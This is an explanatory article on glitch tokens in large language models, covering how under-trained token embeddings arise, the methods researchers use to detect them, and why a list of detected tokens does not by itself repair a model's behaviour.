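# Repairing anomalous token embeddings in large language models: why detection alone does not restore reliable behaviour

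## What tokens and embeddings are, and how some go wrong

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are numbered pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary that its developers choose before training. Some tokens never work properly, and researchers call them glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes an icon library when a user asks about "fort awesome", but describes a game about building forts when the user leaves out the space. The model reads "fort awesome" as several ordinary tokens, but "fortawesome" is a single glitch token.

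The wrong answer is fluent, so a reader who doesn't know the icon library has no reason to doubt it. Such strings appear in product names, database fields and code identifiers. Tang and colleagues warn that misreading one there can spread errors to any software that uses the output.

### From a word to a vector

A tokenizer is a separate program that runs before the model and converts text into pieces called tokens. In OpenAI's GPT-2, the tokenizer starts with the text's individual bytes. The word " duck", including the space before it, has five bytes, one for the space and one for each letter. The tokenizer then applies merge rules in a fixed order of priority, each joining two particular neighbouring pieces into a longer one, until no rule applies. " duck" becomes a single token, number 22,045 in a vocabulary of 50,257. A rarer word would become two or three tokens. Because the rules and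 their order never change, a given text always produces the same token sequence, called its canonical tokenization. Other sequences can decode to the same text, such as " du" followed by "ck", but the tokenizer does not normally produce them.

The merge rules come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which counts the adjacent pairs in a large body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. The ten models Tang and colleagues tested have vocabularies of 32,000 to about 262,000 entries.

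The model receives only the token's number, not the letters d, u, c and k. It uses the number to look up a row in a table called the input embedding matrix, which has one row for each token. In the smallest GPT-2, each row is a list of 768 numbers. Token 22,045 selects row 22,045, which is that token's embedding. Anything the model can do with the word, including spelling it, depends on what training has put into that row and on what the later layers have learned to do with it.

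To write, the model needs a second lookup in the other direction. Its last layer produces a vector *h*, the hidden state, which sums up the context so far. The model multiplies *h* by each token's output row *e* to get a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(e(i) · h) / Σ exp(e(j) · h), with the sum over every token j in the vocabulary.

Some models use separate matrices to read input tokens and predict output tokens, while others use one matrix for both, which is called weight tying or tied embeddings. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) recommended tying because it made small networks better at prediction and reduced the number of parameters. Practice has since split by model size. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2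 and Gemma tie their embeddings, that Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 do not, and that the Qwen3 family ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters but not in those of 8 billion or more. This choice determines what happens to the embedding of a token that the model never sees during training.

### A tokenizer from one dataset, a model from another

Developers often build the tokenizer on one body of text and train the model on a different one. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found a consequence of this mismatch by accident while clustering the embeddings of GPT models. The tokens nearest the cluster centres repeatedly included strange strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it did so reliably until an apparent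 patch in February 2023. They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and retested the few thousand remaining suspects with ChatGPT, which left 374 problem tokens.

Their partial explanation was that the tokenizer's text came from scraped web pages, while the model's training text was more heavily curated. Many of the strings look as if they came from the back ends of online shops, Reddit threads or game log files. If a username appears often enough on forum pages, BPE gives it its own token. If the training set then leaves those pages out, the model has an embedding row for the username but almost no text to learn it from.

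*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a later study of many more models, traces such tokens to the same disconnect between building a tokenizer and training a model. GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's tokenizer, have comparatively many bad tokens, while GPT-NeoX, which has its own tokenizer, has few.

The oddness of these strings does not seem to explain why models fail to copy them. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) compared how well models repeat anomalous tokens, ordinary English words, and nonsense strings of letters and digits. After three worked examples of copying, GPT-J repeated only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, but all 100 ordinary words and all 100 nonsense strings. The smallest GPT-2 repeated 18 of the 85 anomalous tokens and 89 of the 100 nonsense strings. A nonsense string normally breaks into short, common pieces that appeared many times in the model's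 training data, whereas " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single token.

### Merge residues

A token can get too little training even when the tokenizer and model share the same data. BPE builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, and it keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. For example, it creates " includ", which is frequent at that point, before it creates " include" and " including". The longer tokens then replace " includ" in nearly every occurrence, so it is rarely used. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, call these tokens intermediate merge residues. Their examples from the Qwen tokenizers include " delet" and " tremend", and they estimate that residues make up about 10% of the tokens in some widely used tokenizers.

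Sun and colleagues' definition of a residue has two parts. The first is a ratio, F1 / (F1 + F2), where F1 counts how often the token appears on its own in the final tokenization and F2 counts how often longer tokens built from it by merging appear. If " includ" appeared 10 times on its own and the longer tokens appeared 9,990 times (invented figures), the ratio would be 0.001. A low ratio alone would also flag useful tokens such as "import" and the prefix "re", which are part of many longer tokens, so the second part measures how varied a token's neighbours are. Few endings can follow " includ", but almost anything can follow "import". A residue has a low ratio and little variety among its neighbours on at least one side.

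Residues appear in misspellings and around unusual punctuation, and sometimes in correct but less common words. In one of the paper's examples, the tokenizer splits " democratically" into " democr" and "atically", both residues. Other languages have them too. In Qwen's vocabulary, token 115,135 is the Chinese idiom 莫名其妙 ("confusing"), and token 115,134 is the idiom's first three characters, which never stand alone in Chinese.

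### What training does to an unseen token's input row

Training changes each number in the model according to its gradient, which measures how the prediction error would respond to a small change in that number. Press and Wolf wrote out the gradients for the input and output embedding matrices, and they differ greatly. A row of the input matrix has a non-zero gradient only when the model is reading that row's token. If the token never appears in the training text, its input row has a gradient of exactly zero throughout training.

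With nothing else acting on it, the row stays at the random values that it had at the start. Usually something else does act. Most training recipes use weight decay, which multiplies the weights at each step by a number slightly below one to stop them from growing too large. An ordinary row makes up the loss through its gradients, but an unseen row cannot. With the common optimizer AdamW, each step multiplies the row by (1 − learning rate × weight decay). At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the row loses 0.00001 of its length per step. After 100,000 steps it has

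(1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 0.37

of its original length, or about 37%. After a million steps it has less than 0.005%.

In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked the formula against OLMoE-1B-7B, a released model whose training text is public. The model has 251 input rows with a length below one millionth. None of those 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text, while every token that did occur had a row of length 0.11 to 0.60. A sample that small cannot prove that a token was absent from all 5.13 trillion training tokens. The lengths are better evidence. Of the 251 rows, 250 have lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², in line with what the formula predicts for a row that shrinks undisturbed through OLMoE's whole training schedule. Even a few real gradients would have moved a row out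 of that range.

A model usually rescales each vector to a standard size before a layer uses it, but this does not repair an embedding row of length 10⁻¹². The rescaling formula contains a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the row is so much smaller than this constant that it stays close to zero. In a transformer, the first attention layer then fills the position with information from earlier tokens, so the upper layers receive the surrounding context and almost nothing about the token itself.

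The affected strings can look ordinary. Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 open-weight model repositories and found near-zero rows for Telugu and Basque word pieces, Mongolian words in Cyrillic script and fragments of program code. The tokenizer does produce these tokens from real text. Near-zero rows for such tokens appeared in 67 of the 190 repositories with untied embeddings (35.3%) and in none of the 101 with tied ones.

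### What training does to its output row

Tied models avoid the shrinkage because every output row gets a gradient at every step. If *t* is the token that comes next, its row moves along the hidden state *h* by an amount proportional to 1 − p(t). The row of every other token *i* moves along −*h* by an amount proportional to p(i). In an untrained model with 50,000 tokens, each token has a probability of about 0.00002, so the correct token's row moves 0.99998 units along *h* and each of the other 49,999 rows moves 0.00002 units along −*h*.

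For an ordinary token, the many small pushes away from *h* and the few large pulls towards it balance out. A token that never appears receives only the pushes. Each push lowers the token's score and hence its probability, so the pushes weaken over time, but they never reverse direction. All unseen tokens receive nearly the same pushes because the hidden states are the same for all of them, so their output rows come to share a direction.

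*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) gave this a mathematical form. If all the hidden states lie on one side of some plane through the origin, there are directions that point away from every hidden state, and the ideal row for an unseen token is infinitely long in such a direction. The proof holds the rest of the model fixed and ignores weight decay, so real rows stop at a finite length. A further theorem shows that, under mild conditions, the best row for a rare token lies close to the best row for a token that never appears. Experiments in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) point to the same cause, specifically the part of the gradient that pushes rare tokens away from the hidden states of other targets. Freezing the rare tokens during training eased a crowding of embeddings that otherwise affected the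 whole vocabulary.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) attributes the whole vocabulary's drift in one direction to the widely used Adam optimizer, whereas earlier accounts attributed it to the pushes alone. In the example above, the 49,999 pushes of 0.00002 exactly cancel the one pull of 0.99998, so plain gradient descent leaves the average embedding where it is. Adam breaks this balance because it divides each row's movement by a running measure of how large that row's gradients have been. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their steps relative to those of common tokens. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk gave all rows the same divisor, the drift almost disappeared. Unseen tokens move only away from the hidden states with either optimizer, but Adam moves them further.

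In a tied model, the row shaped by these pushes is also used as the token's input embedding. For a token that never appears, the first layer therefore receives a vector of normal length that in effect encodes only that the token should not be predicted. Tied matrices are generally shaped more by their output role than by their input role. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B and found that the tied matrix resembled the untied output matrix (average similarity 0.72 after a linear alignment) more than the untied input matrix (0.53).

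So the embedding of a missing token can end up in quite different places in different models. In the smallest GPT-2, " duck" is an average distance from the centre of all the embeddings, at 3.39, while the strange tokens are much closer, at about 1.53. In the largest GPT-2, Rumbelow and Watkins found the strange tokens among those farthest from the centre. They suggested that these embeddings had stayed near their starting values, which differed between the models. Since GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, updates from the output side must also have moved them.

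### Glitch tokens that did get training

Absence from the training text is a common cause of glitch behaviour, but it cannot explain all of it. Land and Bartolo find that typically 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary is severely under-trained. Tang and colleagues, who count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length, find 11.86% to 19.50%. Some of that gap comes from the harder tasks, since models may spell and count badly for reasons unrelated to any one embedding. Yet repetition failures alone make up roughly 7% to 10% of each vocabulary in Tang and colleagues' data. Failures also vary between the study's two Llama 3.1 models, which share one vocabulary. The 8-billion-parameter model fails on 22,026 tokens and the 70-billion-parameter model on 15,878.

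The first catalogue already contained milder cases. Rumbelow and Watkins classed about 133 of their 374 problem tokens as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The confused ones are often fragments of familiar words. For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty". A model that makes this mistake has clearly learned something about the fragment but has hardly ever written it by itself.

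Reading and writing can also fail separately. A model reads the marker that opens every training sequence but never has to predict it, so the marker's input row gets plenty of training while its output row is only pushed away from hidden states. The reverse pattern, a ruined input row with a sound-looking output row, is common in untied models. Of 979 near-zero tokens that Liu and colleagues sampled, 92% had output rows of healthy length. Length is a weak test, though, because an output row that has only been pushed away from hidden states can be long and still useless for choosing when to write the token. A token missing from the training text is likely to have both problems. If a model fails to repeat such a token, we can't tell from that alone whether it misread the token, couldn't write it, or both.

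## How glitch tokens are detected

The most direct way to find glitch tokens is to give the model simple tasks with every token in its vocabulary, such as repeating the token, and note the failures. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) spent more than ten hours testing the 32,000 tokens of Llama-2-7b-chat this way, and about sixty hours testing the 256,000 tokens of Gemma-2b-it. To save time, most detectors first pick out suspicious tokens using something quick to compute, such as the length of an embedding, and then run the slow test only on those.

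### Entries to leave out

Before they look for anything, most researchers remove three kinds of vocabulary entry.

- **Special tokens** are control markers that developers add by hand, such as the one that opens a training sequence.
- **Undecodable tokens** hold only part of a character. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, a Chinese character usually takes three bytes, and a token may contain just two of them.
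- **Unreachable tokens** are entries that the tokenizer never produces from any text.

*Fishing for Magikarp*, by Land and Bartolo, finds unreachable tokens by converting each token to text and tokenizing that text again. A token is unreachable if this produces a different token ID. The usual cause is a configuration error. In Cohere's Command R models, for example, developers had manually added over 1,400 emoji tokens that the tokenizer never used, and their embeddings were clearly untrained.

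These groups can be small. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) removed 229 of the 32,000 entries in Llama-2-7b-chat's vocabulary: 224 unreachable, three special and two undecodable.

Leaving out unreachable tokens is safe as long as all input passes through the tokenizer, but leaving out undecodable ones is harder to defend because real text can produce them. When a byte-level tokenizer meets a rare character with no token of its own, it splits the character into several partial tokens. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, nevertheless leave out undecodable tokens on the grounds that they match no meaningful text from users. Land and Bartolo leave them out because they could not build test prompts for them automatically. Tang and colleagues keep them in and ask the model to list and count bytes instead of characters.

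### Ranking tokens by their embeddings

Land and Bartolo's detector needs only the model's embedding matrices to list candidate glitch tokens. It relies on how training changes the rows of tokens that never appear in the training data. If the model has untied embeddings, the detector computes the length of every input row and ranks the tokens from shortest to longest.

In a tied model the rows do not shrink, so they use direction instead. They pick some tokens that almost certainly never occurred in training, such as the byte values that UTF-8 does not use, and average their output rows into a reference vector *u*. Every token *i* then gets a score, the cosine distance between its row and *u*:

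d(i) = 1 − (e(i) · u) / (|e(i)| |u|)

The score is 0 for a row that points the same way as *u* and 1 for a row at right angles to it. A token with a low score is a suspected glitch token.

Neither ranking has a natural cut-off. Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and test each with three prompts designed to make it the obvious thing to write next. Two of the prompts repeat the token many times. The third asks what the token means, after an example in which the answer begins with the word being defined. They confirm a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on all three prompts. This standard is strict, so a token whose highest probability is 5% counts as normal, although the model would almost certainly write something else.

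To check the shortcut, they ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens of the open model OLMo v1.7 7B. The model failed on 191 of them, and 175 of those were among the 993 tokens ranked most suspicious. Testing only those 993 would have found 92% of the failures with 2% of the tests. The scores also tracked how often each token occurred in OLMo's training data, across counts spanning ten orders of magnitude.

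The cut-off fits some models less well. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens tested failed, so there are probably more failures further down the ranking. The method also depends on how developers trained the model. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so the input embeddings of unseen tokens never shrank, and their length could not be used to detect them. For models with tied input and output embeddings, someone has to choose the reference tokens by hand.

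This arithmetic requires access to the weights. For closed models, Land and Bartolo took suspect tokens from open models with the same tokenizer, put them into a list in Python code, and asked the closed model to reformat the list. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed on many of the strings.

### Looking for clusters

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, noticed that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space. Their detector, GlitchHunter, uses the embedding matrix to link each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer tokens. The Leiden algorithm then divides this network into tightly linked clusters. GlitchHunter samples 5% of each cluster, has the model repeat the sampled tokens, and drops the clusters whose samples contain too few failures. It rebuilds the network from the remaining tokens and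 repeats the process until no more clusters are dropped, then outputs the tokens still in the network.

In Li and colleagues' own tests on eight models, the method took 73 minutes on average, compared with 365 minutes for a search of the whole vocabulary. It found 63% of the glitch tokens, and 99.4% of the tokens it flagged were in fact glitch tokens.

Other groups got much worse results from GlitchHunter. Zhang and colleagues measured an average recall (the share of glitch tokens found) of 27% on five models. Wu and colleagues allowed each detector 2,000 candidates per model. On average, only 83 of GlitchHunter's candidates (about 4%) were glitch tokens, compared with 886 from Land and Bartolo's ranking. The scoring explains part of the gap, because Wu and colleagues count a token only if the model fails on three different prompts, and because GlitchHunter returns clusters rather than a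 ranked list. Even with these differences, a rate of 4% is hard to reconcile with the 99.4% figure.

Clustering is also likely to miss some glitch tokens. Input rows that have shrunk almost to zero are necessarily close to each other, but a glitch token that got a little training can have a row anywhere.

### Classifying the model's activations

Zhang and colleagues ask the model to repeat a token and record its internal activity in selected layers, which are layers 19 to 28 for Llama-2-7b-chat. They record the attention pattern, which is how much weight the model gives to each earlier position, and a set of values inside the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. The MLP values form a dense cloud for normal tokens but scatter widely for glitch tokens.

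The detector, GlitchProber, turns this difference into a list in four steps:

1. It samples 10% of the vocabulary and labels each sampled token by whether the model can repeat it.
2. It compresses the recorded values to 75 numbers per token with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
3. It trains a support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary between two groups, and applies it to the other 90% of the vocabulary.
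4. It runs the repetition test on every token that the classifier has marked as a glitch, and keeps only those that fail.

The time saving comes from the third step, because reading a token's activations takes one pass through the model, while generating a full answer takes about twenty. GlitchProber took 89 minutes per model on average, compared with 1,610 for the exhaustive search.

The paper reports a precision of 100%, but the fourth step guarantees that figure because it applies the same repetition test that the study uses to define a glitch token. Recall is more informative and averages 64%, so the detector misses more than a third of the glitch tokens. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averages 0.78 in the main comparison with other detectors. The abstract gives 0.86, which matches a separate experiment on the effect of removing parts of the method. GlitchProber's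 repair step adjusts some of the same MLP values.

### Searching for uncertainty

Wu and colleagues' detector, GlitchMiner, searches for tokens that leave the model undecided. It asks the model to repeat a token *t*, supplies the opening words of the answer, and examines the probabilities p(v) that the model gives to every possible next token *v*. Their entropy measures how spread out they are:

H(t) = −Σ p(v) log p(v), with the sum over the whole vocabulary.

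Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and it rises as the model spreads the probability across more tokens. In the 2024 version of the paper, Wu and colleagues found that glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal tokens in all ten models they examined.

Computing the entropy for every token would take about as long as testing every token, so GlitchMiner estimates it. From a starting token *c*, it calculates the gradient ∇H(c), which gives the change in entropy for a small change in *c*'s embedding. It then estimates the entropy of the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings:

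H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (e(t) − e(c))

This is like guessing the height of a nearby point on a hillside from the slope underfoot, and the guess gets less reliable with distance. GlitchMiner therefore considers only the neighbouring tokens at each step. It tests the eight with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy, and repeats this until its budget of tests runs out. A token goes on the list only if the model fails to repeat it under all three of the study's prompts.

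With a budget of 2,000 tests, GlitchMiner found 980 glitch tokens per model on average, about 11% more than Land and Bartolo's simple ranking. The gap varied widely between models. On Llama-2-7b-chat, GlitchMiner found 532 and the ranking found 186, but on Qwen2.5-7B the ranking found slightly more, with 1,893 to GlitchMiner's 1,839.

High entropy is also an imperfect sign of a glitch token, because a model can be confidently wrong. ChatGPT consistently treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". If its predictions were as confident as that consistency suggests, a search for high entropy could easily miss the token.

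### Testing every token

A shortcut is good enough for someone who wants examples of glitch tokens. For repair it is less satisfactory, since a token that the detector misses stays broken. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, developed a broader test called GlitchQuiz, and the same group later applied it to the complete vocabularies of ten models for *GlitchPatch*. It uses three tasks that Li and colleagues had introduced:

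| Task | What the model has to do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeat the string | An exact match, byte for byte |
| Spelling | Spell it character by character | The right characters in the right order |
| Length | Count its characters | The right number |

The model always writes its most probable next token, so a second run gives the same result. A token is a glitch token if the model fails any one of the tasks on it.

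These tests measure behaviour, and a model can fail them for reasons unrelated to the embedding. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word, which counted as a failure although the model had evidently processed the word correctly. Punctuation can also cause failures. Li and colleagues' prompts put each token between quotation marks, and nearly half of the glitch tokens they found in GPT-4 contain no letters. A token made of quotation marks and brackets is hard to pick out in such a prompt, and the tokenizer may merge it with the marks around it. Land and Bartolo varied the quotation marks and spacing in their prompts partly for this reason.

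### How the count depends on the test

Four studies have counted the bad tokens in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and their results range from 20 to 6,425.

| Study | Tokens tested | Test | Bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fishing for Magikarp* | 639 | Probability below 1% in all three prompts | 20 |
| Li and colleagues | 32,000 | Any of three tasks, with worked examples and the answer begun | about 2,300 |
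| Fan and colleagues | 31,771 | Repetition, with the answer begun | 4,743 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32,000 | Repetition, plain request | 6,425 |

The first row is for the base model and the others are for the chat version. Li and colleagues' total can be calculated from the number of tokens GlitchHunter found and its recall.

Fan and colleagues removed 229 entries before testing, while Zhang and colleagues tested every entry. This can explain at most 229 tokens of the 1,682-token difference between their counts. Differences in the prompts probably explain most of the rest. Both studies asked the model to repeat the token, but Fan and colleagues also supplied the beginning of the answer, which left the model little to do except copy. Li and colleagues supplied the beginning of the answer and three worked examples, and they counted even fewer failures, although their model had to pass two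 extra tasks. The number of glitch tokens detected therefore falls as the prompt gives more help. The studies may also have marked the answers differently, which could explain part of the difference.

The choice of tasks affects the number of tokens flagged as much as the wording does. Tang and colleagues recalculated their results for the ten newer models under three definitions. Testing repetition alone flags 146,079 tokens. Adding a spelling task raises the total to 207,604, and adding a length task raises it to 265,098, which is between 11.9% and 19.5% of each model's vocabulary. About 22% of the tokens in the largest set fail only the length task, ranging from 15% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 29% in Mistral-7B.

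### Bad embeddings or bad counting?

Tang and colleagues argue that most failures on the length task must be specific to the token, not a result of poor counting in general, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes. If the models simply could not count characters, they reason, more than a minority of tokens would fail. They add that the four repair methods they compared rank in the same order under all three definitions.

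The first argument shows that these models can count the characters of most tokens, but not that the embedding is at fault when they fail. Some strings are harder to count than others, so a model that is mediocre at counting would also pass on most tokens and fail on a particular few. A pass is not conclusive either, because most tokens are short and a model will sometimes guess the right number.

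Tang and colleagues' own figures suggest that general skill plays a large part in length-only failures. Llama 3.1 has the same vocabulary at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, but the number of tokens that fail only the length task drops from 5,447 in the smaller model to 2,390 in the larger, a fall of 56%. Repetition failures fall by only 14%, from 11,733 to 10,049. Similarly, the larger of the two Gemma 4 models has 51% fewer length-only failures than the smaller, but only 7% fewer repetition failures. Better embeddings in the larger models could explain some of this, but if bad embeddings were the main cause of both kinds of failure, the two counts should fall by more similar percentages.

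A more direct test would give the model the same string as a sequence of ordinary tokens. If it then counts correctly, the single token was the problem, and if it still fails, the problem is probably its counting. Until someone separates the two cases, the repetition count is the safer estimate of how many tokens a model cannot handle. The three-task count is better treated as an upper estimate, because it includes some failures caused by ordinary weakness at spelling and arithmetic.

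### What a detector delivers

Lists of glitch tokens do not carry over well from one model to another, even when the models share a tokenizer. Li and colleagues found that the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 had only about a third of their glitch tokens in common. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the overlap was 65%. The token that started the subject, " SolidGoldMagikarp", is a confirmed failure in GPT-J and Phi-2, but Land and Bartolo's test did not confirm it in the two GPT-2 models they examined, even though it comes from GPT-2's tokenizer. Whichever method researchers use, the resulting list of token numbers holds for one checkpoint (one saved version of a model's weights) under one set of prompts.

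## Why detection leaves the model's behaviour unchanged

A detector produces a list of token IDs, but the model does not use that list when it processes text. Suppose a developer records in a file that "fortawesome" is a glitch token. The next time a user types the word, the tokenizer applies the same merge rules and produces the same ID. That ID selects the same embedding row, and the layers do the same arithmetic on it.

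Tang and colleagues prove that a model gives every possible answer the same probability as before if the token IDs, weights, position IDs, attention mask and decoding settings all stay the same. They use this to show that their repair spares normal tokens, but the proof applies equally to a glitch token that someone has found and not repaired.

Asking again doesn't help much. Many chatbots pick each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so a second try may give a different answer, but the probabilities stay the same. If each try has a 5% chance of giving the right answer, ten tries have a 40% chance of giving it at least once. But a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which try was right.

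To get better answers, a developer has to change the token IDs that reach the model, the embedding row, or the computation in the layers. The list of anomalous tokens shows where to make the change but not what the new value should be.

### A normal-looking vector can still be wrong

In a hypothetical model, each embedding row has only two numbers. Healthy rows all have length 1, so they lie on a circle. The later layers use a row's direction to determine its content. Rows near (0.8, 0.6) represent water birds, and rows near (−0.8, 0.6) represent hand tools. The layers can recover the spelling and meaning of "fortawesome" only from a row within 10 degrees of the direction (0, −1).

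During training, the row for "fortawesome" shrank to (0.001, 0.001), so a detector that measures length flags it. Any point on the circle would pass the detector because they all have a normal length, but only 20 of the 360 degrees give the model the right word. For example, stretching the row to length 1 without turning it gives about (0.71, 0.71), which is 8 degrees from the water birds. The detector would no longer flag the row, but the model would write about ducks.

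This mistake is much easier to make with real embeddings, which have many more dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 uses 768, and in that many dimensions fewer than one in 10⁴⁹ directions lies within 60 degrees of a chosen one. Requiring a repaired vector to have a normal length therefore narrows the search very little. The fraction isn't the chance that a random repair succeeds, because a real model may accept quite different vectors for the same word.

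The other detection scores also don't show what the correct row would be. In a model with tied embeddings, turning a token's row away from the average untrained row removes the similarity that flagged it, but doesn't give it the correct direction. Adjusting a row until the model's predictions become less uncertain can lead the model to assign high probability to the wrong word.

An experiment with new vocabulary entries shows the difference in real models. In *Token Distillation*, Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025) added frequent biomedical words to eight models as single tokens, compared several ways of setting their input embeddings, and tested the models on biomedical questions containing those words.

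| How the new rows were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new tokens; the words stay in their original pieces | 66.5 |
| Rows adjusted until later hidden states match those for the original pieces | 64.6 |
| Average of the pieces' embeddings | 60.8 |
| Random rows with the mean and spread of real embeddings | 57.5 |

Each coordinate of the random rows looks normal, but the rows lower the models' scores by 9 points. Averaging the embeddings of each word's pieces recovers about a third of that loss, and matching the hidden states recovers nearly four-fifths. Scores stay well above zero even with random rows because most words in each question are unaffected. The new tokens stood for words the models could already read in pieces, so they are an easier case than a glitch token whose string the model may never have seen in any form.

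The information for a repair therefore has to come from somewhere other than the detector, and existing methods use three main sources:

- **Neighbouring tokens.** GlitchEdit, the embedding editor that Tang and colleagues developed, mixes the damaged row with the rows of normal neighbours. If a method finds the neighbours by their distance from the damaged row, they may have nothing to do with the string.
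- **The token's own parts.** The model reads the string as several ordinary tokens, and its response to them becomes the target. This works only as well as the model understands the parts, and a token that stands for a single byte has none.
- **Labelled answers.** Fan and colleagues train their repair on prompts paired with the correct responses. For a repetition task these are easy to produce, because the correct response is the string itself. But an answer that merely repeats "fortawesome" contains its spelling and nothing about icon libraries.

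### How the error spreads through the layers

Measurements on Llama-2-7b-chat suggest that the later layers do not correct a bad embedding. Zhang and colleagues gave the model 6,425 prompts containing glitch tokens and the same number containing normal tokens, and recorded the attention patterns and MLP values in every layer. They compared the two groups using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that the values in one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. The groups differed most in layers 19 to 31, which are nearest the output. They conclude that an error with little effect in the early layers grows as it passes through the network.

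Fan and colleagues found the same trend in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The gap widened with depth and was larger inside the MLP than in the output of the attention heads.

Neither result proves that the layers amplify the error. Values in the later layers of a transformer often cover a wider range, which alone would increase the distance. The last layers also prepare the next word, and Zhang and colleagues had sorted the tokens by whether the model then wrote the correct word. Some of the difference in those layers therefore comes from the model preparing a wrong answer. Their repair also suggests that the place with the largest gap is not the best place to intervene, since changing values very close to the output made the repair less effective and they stopped at layer 28.

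Research on ordinary words suggests that the trouble begins much earlier. A word such as "unhappiness" may reach the model as "un", "h" and "appiness", and the model has to combine the pieces before it can use the word. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) traced how Llama-2-7B does this. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of the word attends strongly to the pieces before it. The MLPs in the following layers add a representation of the whole word at the last piece's position. Kaplan and colleagues call the stored set of such words an inner lexicon.

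In one experiment, researchers split single-token words at random, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the last piece's hidden state with every input embedding in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the original word's embedding was the closest more than 80% of the time. For 93.2% of the words, it was the closest in at least one layer.

In a further test, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP updates that carried the whole word, which they found in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates had almost no effect. Removing the updates that carried the word also made the model worse at recalling facts about it. With country names split in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. This fell to 74% when they removed random updates and to 41% when they removed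 those carrying the country's name.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found a related sign in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained simple classifiers to identify the token at a given position, and the tokens before it, from the hidden state at that position. At the last token of a known name such as "Star Wars", the classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers, as if the model had replaced the separate pieces with the whole name. The effect is clear on average but unreliable for individual words. When Feucht and colleagues used it to list the words a model represents as wholes, they recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words in their texts.

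Models assemble words at different depths. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, swapped activations between matched inputs and found that Llama-2-7B assembles English words in layer 1. Across twelve models, assembly took 1 to 5 layers in models that encode positions by rotating vectors, as most current models do, and 5 to 10 in models with a learned vector for each position. The later layers reported by Kaplan and colleagues do not necessarily conflict with this, because they measured when the finished word becomes readable, not where the model assembles it.

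None of these three studies tested glitch tokens, but together they suggest what goes wrong. The early layers use a token's embedding to identify the word. If the embedding is nearly empty or points the wrong way, they identify no word or the wrong one, and every later layer works from that result. The model normally identifies the word well before layer 19. A correction at that layer can still change what the model writes, but it has to supply the information that the early layers failed to retrieve.

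The damage can also spread to other positions. When the tokenizer splits " democratically" into " democr" and "atically", a poorly trained row for " democr" gives the model poor information at "atically" too, even if the row for "atically" is sound.

How much a repair can restore depends on whether the model learned the word's meaning in training. If a model describes the icon library when a user types "fort awesome", it has learned about the library and can retrieve that information through ordinary tokens. A better embedding for the single token "fortawesome" could connect it to the same information. For an obscure username that never appeared in the training text, a repair might let the model copy or spell the name, but it can't supply a meaning that the model never learned.

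Kaplan and colleagues suggest that a model's inner lexicon may lack some real words too. When they inserted the hidden state of a multi-token word into a prompt asking the model to repeat it, the model failed to repeat 22.6% of the words correctly, whichever layer the hidden state came from. The model may still store some of these words in a form that this test doesn't reveal.

### Reading and writing need separate repairs

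In a model with untied embeddings, replacing a token's input row does not change its output row. The model may then process "fortawesome" correctly in a user's prompt but still be unable to generate that token.

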